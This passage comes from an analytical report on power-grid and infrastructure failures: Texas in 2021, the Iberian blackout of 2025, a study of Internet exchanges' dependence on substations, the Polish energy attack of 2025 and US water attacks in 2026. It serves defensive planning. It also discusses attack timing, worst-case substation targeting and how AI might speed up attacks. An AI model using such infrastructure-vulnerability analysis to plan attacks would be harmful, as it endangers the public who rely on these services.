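Assuming one-to-one dependence is also too optimistic because a single compressor station can serve many power stations. Suppose ten 300 MW stations each have their own gas supplier, and each supplier has an independent 5% chance of failing. The expected loss is 150 MW, and the chance of losing all ten stations is about one in ten trillion. If all ten instead rely on one compressor with a 5% chance of failing, the expected loss is the same, but the chance of losing all ten rises to 5%. On-site fuel is most valuable at stations that share a supplier.

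Some of the dependencies were logical, meaning that they came from contracts and rules and would not appear on a map of the pipes. Only 29% of the gas-fired units with fuel outages had firm contracts for both the gas and its transport. Texas rules also put homes and hospitals ahead of power stations for gas in an emergency. On 12 February, the state's gas regulator moved many power stations up to second place.

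### Why a restart could have taken weeks

After a total blackout, a grid restarts from black-start units, generators that can start without outside power. These supply the power to start other stations in sequence. ERCOT had 28 black-start units, all with gas as their main fuel. Six were out of service or running below capacity when the grid's frequency was collapsing, and 82% of the 28 had at least one problem during the cold spell.

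FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) found that ERCOT's simulations, which had confirmed that it had enough black-start units to restart the grid, assumed an uninterrupted gas supply. But most gas production, processing and transport needs electricity. The ratio of 0.22 applies to a grid that was still serving most of its customers. In a total blackout, every gas site without backup power would stop at once, and the black-start units might have only the gas left in the pipes and their stored fuel.

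Italy's restart was quick partly because it could draw power from its neighbours. Texas has only small links to other grids and could not have relied on them. Community Impact's *Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021) reports that ERCOT's chief executive at the time, Bill Magness, said a statewide blackout could take weeks or longer to fix. Utility Dive quotes him as saying it would last "an indeterminate amount of time". Magness was defending his decision to cut off millions of people, and no published simulation supports a particular number of weeks. But the state of the black-start units makes a restart as quick as Italy's very unlikely.

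### What Texas changed

Before the storm, most of the gas production and processing sites that investigators surveyed were not on the lists of critical customers that utilities avoid cutting off. The state's application form excluded "field services", which may have discouraged producers from applying. Kenneth Medlock, an energy economist at Rice University, told The Texas Tribune that the gas system had become a "single point of failure" that regulators did not see.

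A Texas law passed in June 2021 ordered officials to map the electricity supply chain and to write rules for designating critical gas sites. Only sites prepared for severe weather can qualify. Power stations had to take specified winter measures by December 2021, and FERC reports that Texas adopted similar requirements for critical gas sites in August 2022. ERCOT also planned to require black-start units to store enough backup fuel for 72 hours at full output, starting with its 2024 contracts. Seventy-two hours is slightly longer than the load shedding lasted in 2021, but much shorter than the restart Magness described. ERCOT can waive the rule if too few units qualify.

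Texas utilities must reserve at least a quarter of their load for automatic shedding, and they also avoid cutting off hospitals and police stations. In 2021 that left too few circuits to rotate the outages properly. Each newly protected gas site removes another circuit from the rotation, so utilities should give priority to the sites that supply power stations. Backup generators would protect gas sites without removing circuits from the rotation.

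Later winters are harder to interpret. FERC lists official reviews of storm Elliott, in December 2022, and of the storms of January 2024, and in November 2024 NERC and equipment makers were still discussing problems with preparing generators for the cold. A winter without a blackout would not prove that the reforms work, since Texas went ten years between load shedding in a 2011 cold spell and the much larger failure in 2021. More than 40% of the generator owners questioned in ERCOT and a neighbouring region said they had not adopted specific recommendations made after 2011. Those recommendations were voluntary, so the binding rules Texas has now are a better reason for confidence than a few winters without blackouts.

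The restart problem has had less attention. In 2023 FERC and NERC recommended that the gas and electricity industries write a joint restart plan, but could not require them to. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) extended the study from Texas to the other two main US grids.

### An attack with and without the cold

The units that failed across the region had an average capacity of 185 MW. To remove 34,000 MW for more than two days without the cold, an attacker would need to disable about 180 units of that size, or about 70 units of 500 MW each. That operation would be on the scale of GovAI's scenario and have the same coordination problems. The attacker would also lack the record demand, the frozen wells and the icy roads that kept repair crews away. Cutting power to gas sites would not make up for this, because the loop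 between gas and electricity added so little.

An attack during a cold spell could be much smaller. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 15 February, the loss of five generators in five minutes was enough to bring ERCOT close to collapse. The same loss a few hours later would probably have meant only more load shedding. Forecasts gave about a week's warning of the cold, but nobody could have predicted when those few minutes would come. An attacker would need hidden access to several sites beforehand and the ability to act quickly when they did. AI could help with speed, but perhaps less with staying hidden.

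The cold would also make each day without power more harmful. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the Texas losses at $80 billion to $130 billion. Even if all 4.5 million people had been without power for four days, the losses would be at least $4,400 per person per day, about 30 times the average implied by GovAI's scenario. The Dallas Fed's estimate probably includes damage that the cold would have done anyway. A narrower estimate, which counts only the value of the lost electricity, is $4.3 billion. Still, an attack in severe cold could reach a $10 billion threshold by cutting off far fewer than 10 million people for a week.

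Grid and pipeline operators should therefore also treat a forecast of extreme cold as a security warning. Many pipelines staffed their compressor stations around the clock in 2021, and the same crews could run equipment by hand if an intruder interfered with the controls. ERCOT could also shed more load at the start of an emergency. Its first two orders in 2021, 25 minutes apart, were for 1,000 MW each. Larger early cuts would shorten the period in which a few more losses could bring down the grid.

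## The power grid and the Internet: Spain and Portugal in 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire power supply. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators and successor to UCTE, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. Traffic lights failed at once and mobile networks over the afternoon, but the buildings at the core of the Internet mostly kept running.

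### A cascade of rising voltage

Spain's grid failed in 2025 because of a voltage problem, whereas Italy in 2003 and Texas in 2021 ran short of power. Spain was exporting about 5,000 MW when its grid began to fail.

Some of the energy in an alternating-current grid flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work, a flow engineers call reactive power. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and producing it raises the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that a heavily loaded power line absorbs reactive power and a lightly loaded one produces it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power.

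Conventional power stations can absorb more reactive power when the voltage rises, but Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. If plants absorb 1 Mvar for every 5 MW they generate, a 500 MW fall in output would reduce absorption by 100 Mvar, which would raise the voltage even if it was already too high. Only ten conventional stations were available to control voltage that day, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants are. Another station had withdrawn the evening before, and the grid operator did not replace it for the middle of the day.

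Half an hour before the collapse, power began to swing back and forth across the grid, first within Spain and Portugal and then between them and eastern Europe. Operators calmed the second set of swings by reconnecting ten lines and reducing exports to France. Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), an account of the panel's 472-page final report, describes what happened next.

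| Time | Event in Spain | Effect on the power balance (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output | −500 |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units cut output or disconnect | −208 |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Net demand on local grids rises, partly because rooftop panels disconnect | −317 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer disconnects, along with the plants behind it | −355 |
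| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations disconnect | −727 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect | −928 |

These changes add up to about 3,000 MW in 78 seconds. Each disconnection removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and disconnected more plants. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected two seconds later. The last link, a direct-current line, was still sending power out of Spain when it failed at 12:33:24.

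Automatic load shedding, which is meant to correct a shortage of generation, worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. According to Bialek, it made the overvoltage worse, because the customers it disconnected had been absorbing reactive power and loading the lines. The grid would have collapsed even without load shedding.

The overload models described earlier would not predict this kind of cascade, because Spain's lines were carrying less power than usual and spare capacity would not have helped. DC power flow models would not predict it either, because they leave out voltage. Even an accurate ranking of Spanish substations by load could not have revealed the weakness.

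Much of the weakness was in settings and procedures. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Spain also let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, the same level above which some generators were allowed to disconnect. Connecting more shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) puts the share in use at 12:32 at about 58%. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically.

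The panel's simulations showed that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), rejects the popular explanation that Spain had too much renewable energy. Bialek is more critical of Spain, arguing that it built renewables without adapting how it ran the grid. Portugal's larger wind and solar plants do help control voltage, and none of the country's generators disconnected until the final seconds, which supports his argument.

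### Was it a cyberattack?

Investigators found no evidence that a cyberattack caused the blackout. The Government of Spain (2025) assigned more than 75 people to examine the grid operator, the regional control centres and the power plants. They did find security gaps and badly configured protections that could expose the grid in future.

The panel could not establish why most of the last 928 MW disconnected, and the government's committee complained of contradictory and missing data. These gaps are a weak reason to suspect an attacker, because the known voltage problems are enough to explain the collapse.

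In a future incident, grid operators would struggle to tell tampering from a fault because they cannot see or control most rooftop solar systems. The panel wants operators to check the protective settings at power plants and to investigate every unexpected disconnection, including those on ordinary days. These checks could also reveal settings that an intruder had changed. They would be especially useful against an AI-enabled attack, which might change settings at many sites faster than people could inspect them.

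### Restarting the grid

Operators restarted some power stations independently and imported power from France and Morocco. Several regions of Spain failed to restart on their own and had to wait for their neighbours, as Sicily did in 2003. Portugal's grid was fully back after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 16. Even if all 55 million people had been without power for 16 hours, the outage would have totalled 37 million person-days, about a twentieth of the total in GovAI's $100 billion scenario.

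The transmission operators' own phone systems kept working, but those of many local grid companies and power stations failed, which slowed the restart. The panel recommends at least 24 hours of backup for voice and data links that do not rely on public networks. That much backup would have outlasted this blackout by eight hours, but it would not have covered the multi-week restart feared in Texas.

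### The order in which services failed

Services failed roughly in the order in which their backup ran out.

| Service | Backup | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals and most petrol stations | Usually none | Failed at once |
| Home oxygen concentrators | Usually no battery, or two to eight hours in portable models | Many patients had to go to hospital |
| Major Portuguese hospitals | Generators | Fuel was dangerously low after about five hours |
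| Mobile networks | Different at each mast | Worst after about seven and a half hours |
| Internet exchanges and large data centres | Typically 12 hours of fuel or more | Mostly kept running |

*Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025) found that none of Spain's ambulance services had a plan for a blackout. At least one person died when a home ventilator stopped. Trains halted, and people were trapped in lifts. Card terminals lost both power and connections, so many shops could take only cash.

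In Portugal, electric water pumps failed at several hospitals, which had to stop dialysis. Some clinics without generators moved their vaccines to supermarket refrigerators. Goiana-da-Silva, Madureira-Fonseca and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped run the response, describe in *When the lights went out* how fuel deliveries got stuck. Traffic lights were out, roads jammed, and tankers bound for hospitals needed police escorts. The loss of traffic lights, which had no backup power, therefore shortened the time that services with generators could keep running. A hospital that counts on a fuel delivery after eight hours has only eight hours of dependable backup, even if it has a contract for that delivery.

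Mobile networks had the same trouble. Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* reports that 50% to 100% of users were offline in many areas at the worst point, and that one operator had to ask Portugal's civil protection authorities for help refuelling. Portugal's emergency radio network also failed, and the 112 emergency number was unreachable for a time. The authorities sent text alerts only after six and a half hours, and these reached about 2.5 million people, fewer than half of those intended. The system was overloaded, and more masts would have been working if the alerts had gone out in the first hour.

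Norway and Finland require 4 to 24 hours of backup power at critical mobile sites, while Portugal had no binding minimum. A four-hour backup would have run out well before the worst point of this blackout.

### Less traffic, but a working core

Internet traffic fell as soon as the power failed, mainly because homes and offices had lost electricity. Converge Digest's *Madrid Internet Traffic Dropped 75% During Power Outage* reports that traffic at one large exchange fell from about 1,000 gigabits per second to 252, although the exchange's own equipment kept running. Aben and de Kock (2025), in *How RIS Saw the Iberian Power Outage*, found no significant change in the connections that networks use to exchange routing information.

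Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* describes a power fault inside one major data centre that disrupted global Internet routing more than the blackout had shortly before. Because many networks meet in a few buildings, losing power inside one of them can matter more than losing a country's grid, provided the backup generators start when the grid fails.

### Which substations the exchanges depend on

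The core might not survive a longer blackout. *SPARC* (Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of the grid Europe's Internet exchanges depend on. Networks pass traffic to one another at these exchanges. An exchange can occupy several buildings, and a building can house several exchanges, so the paper counts "presences", each of which is one exchange in one building. It lists 275 exchanges with 1,394 presences in 552 buildings.

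They took the grid data from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map. After discarding street-level equipment and merging duplicates, they had 20,085 substations at 110 kilovolts or more. Data on which substation supplies a building is usually private, so they linked each building to its three nearest substations within 15 kilometres. The model counts a building as without power only when all three have failed.

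The map contained 98.1% of the substations on the Dutch grid operator's list and 96.7% of the relevant ones on the French operator's. Shifting every mapped substation by 5 kilometres cut the Dutch figure to 15%, so the match was not just a result of substations being close together. For 58 of 61 Dutch buildings, the three candidate substations included the one that network operators list as supplying the building's postcode, compared with about a quarter when candidates were drawn at random. Nobody has tested the links between buildings and substations outside the Netherlands, and many buildings have a second supply that the Dutch data do not show.

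The buildings draw on 984 candidate substations. Removing the most widely shared ones first cut power to half of all presences after 159 substations, or 16%. Random removal took 79%, but most of that gap comes from the three-substation rule. If a share *r* of substations fails at random, the chance that a building loses all three is about

$$r^3=\tfrac{1}{2}\quad\text{when}\quad r\approx 0.79$$

so any map with three candidates per building would give the same figure. A better comparison is with maps on which the researchers shuffled the exchanges among the buildings or rewired the links to substations. Those needed 34% and 39%. The real map is therefore about twice as concentrated as chance would make it, because the buildings with the most exchanges tend to share substations.

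### Why the estimate runs from 9% to 52%

To model a cascade, Shreedhar and colleagues then removed the 5% of substations (nearly 1,000, by their counts) that lie on the largest number of shortest paths through the grid. Few of these supply an Internet building, so the direct loss was only 0.1% of presences. But the removals split the grid into 646 islands, and the total loss depended on which islands kept their power.

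Under the first rule, which comes from the interdependent-network model of Buldyrev and colleagues, only the largest island survives. That cut power to 51.7% of presences. Under the second, an island survives if

$$G\ge\beta L$$

where *G* is the capacity of its power stations other than wind and solar, *L* is its peak demand, and β is the share of demand it must be able to meet. The loss was 14.6% when an island had to cover all its demand and 8.8% when it could shed half.

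The second rule correctly predicts what happened in November 2006, when the continental grid split into three islands and all three kept running. The first correctly predicts Italy's collapse after it separated from the grid in 2003. The second rule fails for Italy because it includes power stations that aren't running. Italy has enough capacity today to cover 130% of its demand, but when it separated in 2003, its plants were generating only 75% of the power it was using.

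Data on actual output would correct the result for Italy but not for Spain, which collapsed even though it was generating more power than it used before the disturbance. The first rule gives the right answer for Spain only because the peninsula was the smaller piece. Neither rule includes voltage, so the range of 9% to 52% is best read as the spread between two simple assumptions, and the true figure for a particular event could lie outside it.

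The starting loss is also extreme, since no recorded attack has disabled close to 1,000 transmission substations at once. With a starting loss of 1%, which is still nearly 200 sites, the first rule gives 16.9%, and the second gives 0.1% if islands can shed a quarter of their demand.

Even then, an exchange goes offline only if the blackout outlasts its backup power. The Uptime Institute, whose standards many data centres follow, requires 12 hours of fuel. If every building had exactly that, a 16-hour blackout under the first rule would take the full 51.7% of presences offline, while an 11-hour blackout would take none. If a quarter of the buildings had 48 hours of fuel instead, the 16-hour blackout would take 38.6% offline.

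When tested on the 2025 blackout, the model predicted that the 13 exchanges that operate only in Spain would go offline, assuming every site had 12 hours of fuel. But eight data-centre companies kept their sites in Spain and Portugal running, either because they had more fuel or because their local power supply came back early. The model was too pessimistic about whether the buildings would keep running, and it left out the fall in traffic, which came from the customers' side.

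To see where traffic goes when an exchange fails, the team withdrew test routes from one city at a time and tracked about 405,000 Internet addresses. Typically, two-thirds of the affected addresses moved to the four nearest sites. In continental Europe, most of those sites were on the same synchronous grid. When the simulated cascade took down four metropolitan areas together, between 7% and 40% of each area's addresses moved first to one of the other three, which had also failed. A backup route in a neighbouring country may therefore offer less protection than it seems to.

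### Choosing ten substations to harden

SPARC-SHIELD, the planning method in the same study, chooses which substations to back up, for example with mobile generators that keep them live for 48 hours. It uses the defender-attacker approach of Brown and colleagues. It finds the worst possible attack, backs up the substation that most reduces the damage, then repeats the process with the new worst attack.

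The researchers compared it with five simple rankings, such as ranking substations by the number of buildings each might supply. All the results below assume a 16-hour blackout, 12 hours of fuel in every building and ten hardened substations.

| Threat | Presences offline with no hardening | With the best simple ranking | With SPARC-SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on ten substations | 167 | 80 | 47 |
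| Cascade in which only the largest island survives | 554 | 461 | 362 |
| Cascade in which islands with enough capacity survive | 173 | 162 | 110 |

Following the rankings puts part of the budget into places that the attack or cascade would not affect, and an attacker can move to the next unprotected group. SPARC-SHIELD has its largest relative advantage in the last row, where it prevents almost six times as much loss as the best ranking. The loss there depends on which islands lack power stations, and none of the rankings includes that information.

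The unhardened attack takes 167 of 1,392 presences offline, but only 5 of the 275 exchanges go down completely, because most operate from more than one building.

A defender who underestimates the attacker can also plan poorly. The researchers tried a simpler attack program that picks one substation at a time, and it found only 111 of the 167 presences at risk. A defender who planned against that program would lose 136 presences to the best attack, while one who planned against the best attack would lose 47.

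The best ten substations to protect depend on the threat. When a set chosen for one of the three threats was used against another, it gave 0% to 72% of the protection of a set chosen for that other threat. A compromise set gave 62% to 81% of that protection against each threat. Few planners can be sure which threat they face, so the compromise looks like the sensible default.

The method assumes that a hardened substation survives the attack, which is doubtful if the attacker destroys equipment. A simpler option is to extend the fuel supply at ten well-chosen buildings from 12 hours to 48, which removes 54.5% of the loss even if hardened substations can be destroyed. Hardening a substation protects more presences, because one substation can supply several buildings, but once hardening costs two or three times as much as extra fuel, the fuel is usually better value. Extra fuel also works whatever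 caused the blackout.

### Data centres as a risk to the grid

The power grid also depends on data centres. Large ones are among the biggest customers on some grids, and they protect themselves by switching to their own supply when the voltage dips. If many switch at once, the grid suddenly loses a lot of demand.

On 10 July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds, because automatic equipment kept trying to put the line back into service. Data centres in the area switched to backup power, which removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. NERC's review found that the customers' own protective systems had disconnected the load, without any instruction from the utility. Frequency rose only slightly, but voltage rose enough that grid operators had to lower it. Some data centres then had to reconnect by hand.

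Planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but they have had less reason to prepare for losing an equally large customer. Spain's blackout shows why voltage matters in such a loss. When demand disappears, lines are left lightly loaded and their voltage rises, which a grid already close to its upper limit might not tolerate. The Virginia grid tolerated its loss of demand without a wider blackout. The amount of demand that could leave the grid at once will grow as companies build more data centres in the same places.

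NERC issued an alert in September 2025 with non-binding recommendations on how utilities should study and connect large loads, including how those loads should behave during disturbances. A Texas law passed that June requires new customers of 75 MW or more to let the utility disconnect them when the grid is short of power. That would have helped in February 2021, but a grid with many data centres also needs a rule requiring them to stay connected through short voltage dips, to address the Virginia problem.

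Researchers have also studied whether attackers could destabilise a grid by changing the demand of many devices at once. Utilities can reduce the danger from both faults and attacks by limiting how much load may disconnect on the same signal and by having data centres reconnect in stages. The limits should apply to groups of sites that share a control system or protective settings, because limits on each building alone would not have prevented what happened in Virginia.

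## Coordinated attacks on energy sites: Poland in 2025

On 29 December 2025 attackers damaged equipment at more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They also attacked a manufacturer and two combined heat and power plants that day, the larger of which supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Grid companies lost contact with the farms, but no customer lost electricity or heat. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* describes the operation as the first major coordinated attack on small, scattered generators.

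Poland's computer emergency response team, CERT Polska, led the investigation. Its January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report* covers the farms, the manufacturer and the larger plant, and its August *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* covers the smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents.

### What failed and what kept running

A wind or solar farm feeds the grid through a small substation that usually has no staff. A controller there sends measurements to the local grid company and carries out the company's instructions. When the attackers disabled these controllers, the farms kept generating electricity, but the grid companies could no longer monitor them or adjust them remotely.

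Most industrial devices stay in their last state when they lose communication, according to SecurityWeek's *ICS Devices Bricked Following Russia-Linked Intrusion Into Polish Power Grid*. The farms therefore kept working without their data links, the condition that Korkali and colleagues found decisive in their simulations, which also used the Polish grid.

The damage still carried risks. A grid company that loses contact with a farm cannot tell it to reduce output when there is too much power. In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate faults, so a short circuit there could have done more harm than usual. Dragos' Phil Tonkin told SecurityWeek that technicians could repair some of the damaged devices but could not restore others on site.

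At the larger heat and power plant, security software blocked an attempt to erase the company's computers. CERT Polska found signs of intruders there dating back to March 2025, but could not confirm that the same group was behind both the earlier and later activity.

### The turbine that stopped

At about 7 a.m., the attack on the smaller plant shut down its steam turbine and water treatment system, which interrupted the joint production of heat and electricity. From about 7:30, staff reset the affected controllers and restored the control programs from backups. The outage was short enough that customers did not notice. The attackers remained active in the plant's network until about 10:10, so they could have interfered with the repairs for more than two and a half hours.

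The plant was undergoing maintenance, and its managers assumed that a contractor had made a mistake. They reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. Without them, the only attack that stopped a generator might have been recorded as a contractor's error. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened, partly because resetting the controllers had erased their logs.

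CERT Polska concludes that companies should report "unexplained failures and operational disruptions" as well as confirmed attacks. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* notes that European Union law requires less. Wider reporting would bring in many ordinary faults. But a coordinated attack may look like unrelated faults to the individual owners, and only someone who sees all the reports can notice that the faults happened on the same morning.

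### How much sudden loss the European grid can absorb

CERT Polska acknowledges that the attackers' level of access might have let them disconnect the farms as well as cut their communications. Whether losing the farms' generation would have caused wider failures depends largely on the size of the loss compared with the reserves that grid operators hold.

Poland's grid is synchronised with most of continental Europe's, so power stations in many countries respond to a loss of generation in Poland. According to ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026), fast reserves stop the fall in frequency, typically acting within 30 seconds. Slower reserves then take over and bring the frequency back towards 50 hertz, for which the rules allow 15 minutes.

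Operators have historically held enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, according to ARERA (2025), Italy's energy regulator. That was the loss from the worst combination of outages they expected. ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* replaced this fixed rule with a probabilistic one on 18 December 2025, eleven days before the attack. The new method, set out in Continental Europe TSOs' *Proposal for assumptions and methodology for a FCR probabilistic dimensioning* (2024), is meant to keep the reserve from falling short more than once in 20 years. The 3,000 MW figure is therefore a benchmark, and the reserve on the day of the attack may have differed somewhat.

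ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites* gives a second-hand estimate that the attacks affected about 1,200 MW of capacity, or 5% of Poland's output. The 1,200 MW is 40% of the benchmark.

A rough calculation shows what losing it all at once would have done. European rules allow the frequency to settle up to 0.2 hertz away from 50. If a loss of 3,000 MW would use up that whole margin, and the reserves respond in proportion, then a loss of *P* megawatts lowers the frequency by

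$$\Delta f=0.2\times\frac{P}{3000}\ \text{hertz}$$

An even split of 1,200 MW across 30 sites gives 40 MW per site.

| Sites disconnected at once | Generation lost (MW) | Share of the 3,000 MW benchmark | Fall in frequency (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.3% | 0.003 |
| 30 | 1,200 | 40% | 0.08 |
| 75 | 3,000 | 100% | 0.20 |

Losing every affected site would have left the frequency at about 49.92 hertz until the slower reserves took over. Deviations of more than 0.05 hertz from 50 hertz are fairly common, and ENTSO-E recorded 13,922 minutes of them in 2025, or 2.6% of the year. The actual loss would probably have been less than 1,200 MW, since wind farms rarely run at full capacity and solar farms produce little on a snowy December day.

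The reserve provides less margin than the table suggests because the whole continent shares it. If 2,000 MW had already failed elsewhere a few minutes earlier, losing the Polish sites would have raised the total to 3,200 MW. Automatic load shedding would still have been available to prevent a collapse, but some customers could have lost power. An attacker who waits until the grid has already lost supply needs to disable fewer sites, as would have been true in Texas in February 2021.

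### Would disconnecting the farms have caused a blackout?

Polish and American experts disagreed about how losing all 30 farms would have affected the Polish grid. CERT Polska reports that it would not have affected the grid's stability at the time. Zero Day's *Attack Against Poland's Grid Disrupted Communication Devices at About 30 Sites* reports that Dragos thought a sudden loss of that size could move the grid's frequency enough to cause failures in other systems, but expected any outages to be local.

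The size of the reserve supports the Polish view, at least on frequency. Zero Day compares the danger to the blackout in Spain and Portugal, which it attributes partly to changes in frequency, but the expert panel there found that rising voltage caused the collapse. The comparison is still worth taking seriously, because a reserve of 3,000 MW spread across Europe cannot correct the voltage in one Polish province or help if the lines into that province overload. The affected sites were in different parts of the country, which made both problems less likely. The same 1,200 MW concentrated in one area would need a separate study, with a model that includes voltage.

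Officials also described the danger differently. Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the system was never at risk, while a senior minister said Poland had come "very close" to a blackout for almost 500,000 people. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* likewise warns of 500,000 people losing electricity, but The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* mentions heating instead. Heating seems more likely to be correct, because the larger plant supplies heat to almost exactly 500,000 customers.

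When a power station fails, electricity arrives from other countries within seconds, but a city's hot-water network isn't connected to others that could replace the lost heat. During a cold spell, losing 500 MW of wind power would therefore probably do less harm than losing one large heating plant. Money for protecting energy sites in Poland should go first to heating plants and to spare boilers that can run without the main plant's control system.

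### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

Earlier attacks in Ukraine did cut power to customers. ThaiCERT's *Sandworm Hackers Target Polish Power Plants Using DynoWiper Malware* (2026) reports that the December 2015 attack affected more than 230,000 people, and Zero Day's *Cyberattack Targeting Poland's Energy Grid Used a Wiper* gives 250,000. Power was back within about six hours. An attack in 2016 blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour.

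In 2015 the attackers struck control centres that each managed electricity for a whole region, and in 2016 they struck a transmission substation, so a few successful intrusions affected many people. The roughly 30 successful intrusions in Poland affected no one, because each farm supplies only a little power and other generators can replace it.

The attackers in 2015 disconnected the power and disabled the remote controls that operators would have used to reconnect it, so crews had to restore it by hand. In Poland the attackers broke the remote controls but left the power connected. Dragos could not establish whether they had tried to do more, because many of the devices and networks kept too few logs.

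If the attackers had disconnected the farms, technicians would probably have had to visit each one, as in Ukraine, and snowstorms would have slowed them. But the grid could have run without the farms in the meantime, whereas Ukrainian customers had to wait for crews to restore their power.

### What many small sites change

An attacker gains little from disconnecting a single wind farm. Exceeding the 3,000 MW benchmark would require disconnecting more than 75 sites of 40 MW at nearly the same time, all running at full output. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers had the skill to cause more damage but would have needed considerable time to prepare for each site. It also reports that Dragos considered the operation rushed and opportunistic.

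The attackers spent 11 days studying the smaller heat and power plant, according to The Record, and stopped production only briefly. At that rate, one team would need more than two years to study 75 sites, and ten teams would need about 12 weeks. AI agents working in parallel could in principle study all 75 in 11 days. That would remove much of the labour, but the attackers would still have to keep the intrusions hidden until the last site was ready, which is the harder part of the coordination limit that GovAI identified.

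Preparing the attack takes much less time if the sites are alike. Owners often install the same equipment with the same settings at every farm, which keeps maintenance cheap. Dragos warns that when sites share a weakness, "a single exploit becomes a system-wide compromise". The number of farms is then a poor measure of how hard the attack would be, and the failures have a common cause.

Small sites are also hard to defend. Dragos notes that they have tight budgets, depend on remote connections and often fall below the size at which security rules apply. Thirty 40 MW farms together have the capacity of a large power station, but they may all be exempt if the size threshold is applied to each farm separately.

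Regulators could apply the size test to groups of sites with the same equipment, settings or remote connection. If no group could exceed 1,000 MW, an attacker would need to succeed against at least four groups to exceed the benchmark. Owners would have to pay to stock different parts and train staff on different equipment, and each added product could have its own flaws. The limit would make most sense for the largest owners and the most common equipment, where one flaw could affect the most capacity.

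Cheaper measures would shorten recovery. The smaller heat and power plant restarted quickly because it had backup copies of its control programs. Every site should store such copies where an intruder on its network cannot reach them. Owners should also share a stock of spare controllers. If a wind or solar farm can run safely for weeks without remote control, technicians have time to replace damaged controllers.

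### Which Russian service was responsible?

Investigators agree that the attackers had links to Russia but disagree about which intelligence service they worked for. CERT Polska traced the servers and other devices used in the attack to a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which analysts link to Centre 16 of the Federal Security Service (FSB). CERT Polska noted that nobody had publicly tied this group to a destructive attack before.

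The security company ESET attributed the attacks with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group in Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. It based this on similarities to Sandworm's earlier destructive software and methods. Dragos attributed them with moderate confidence to Electrum, its name for a group that overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska saw some of the same similarities but considered them too general to establish who was responsible, though it did not rule out Sandworm's involvement.

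On 13 July 2026 Britain and the EU formally blamed Centre 16. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) welcomed the EU's announcement. The EEAS's *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union* accuses Centre 16 of sabotaging heat and power "plants", a plural that may include the smaller plant. CERT Polska's August report does not attribute the attack on the smaller plant, although CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) treats it as part of the same campaign.

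The official attribution seems more likely to be correct because it matches the evidence from the attackers' servers, and governments may also have intelligence they cannot publish. For deterrence, which of the two Russian services was responsible matters less than how long formal attribution took. Six and a half months is too slow to influence an attacker who plans to strike again the same winter.

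### Did the attackers use AI?

The only sign of AI use that CERT Polska found was a destructive script, used against the manufacturer, that was "likely generated largely by an LLM" (large language model). CERT Polska does not report that AI chose the sites, planned the intrusions or coordinated them, and the Dragos and British government accounts do not mention AI. Some of the damage at the farms was automated, but ordinary scripts can do that. One short script is not enough to call this an AI-enabled attack.

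The script contained nothing distinctive, so CERT Polska could not use it to identify the attackers. ESET's case for Sandworm rested on similarities between old and new software, and such evidence will become scarcer if attackers let AI write more of their code. Investigators would then depend more on tracing servers and network traffic, which requires logs that many of the Polish sites lacked.

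## Attacks on water systems: the United States in 2026

Seven months after the attacks in Poland, intruders interfered with the controls of more than 30 water systems in Minnesota within about two days. Similar attacks followed in at least 11 other states. Some customers lost pressure for a few hours or had to boil their water, but officials knew of no illness. The systems failed together because they had the same kinds of equipment and weaknesses. Most of them share no pipes, so one failure could not cause the next.

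### From the April warning to the summer attacks

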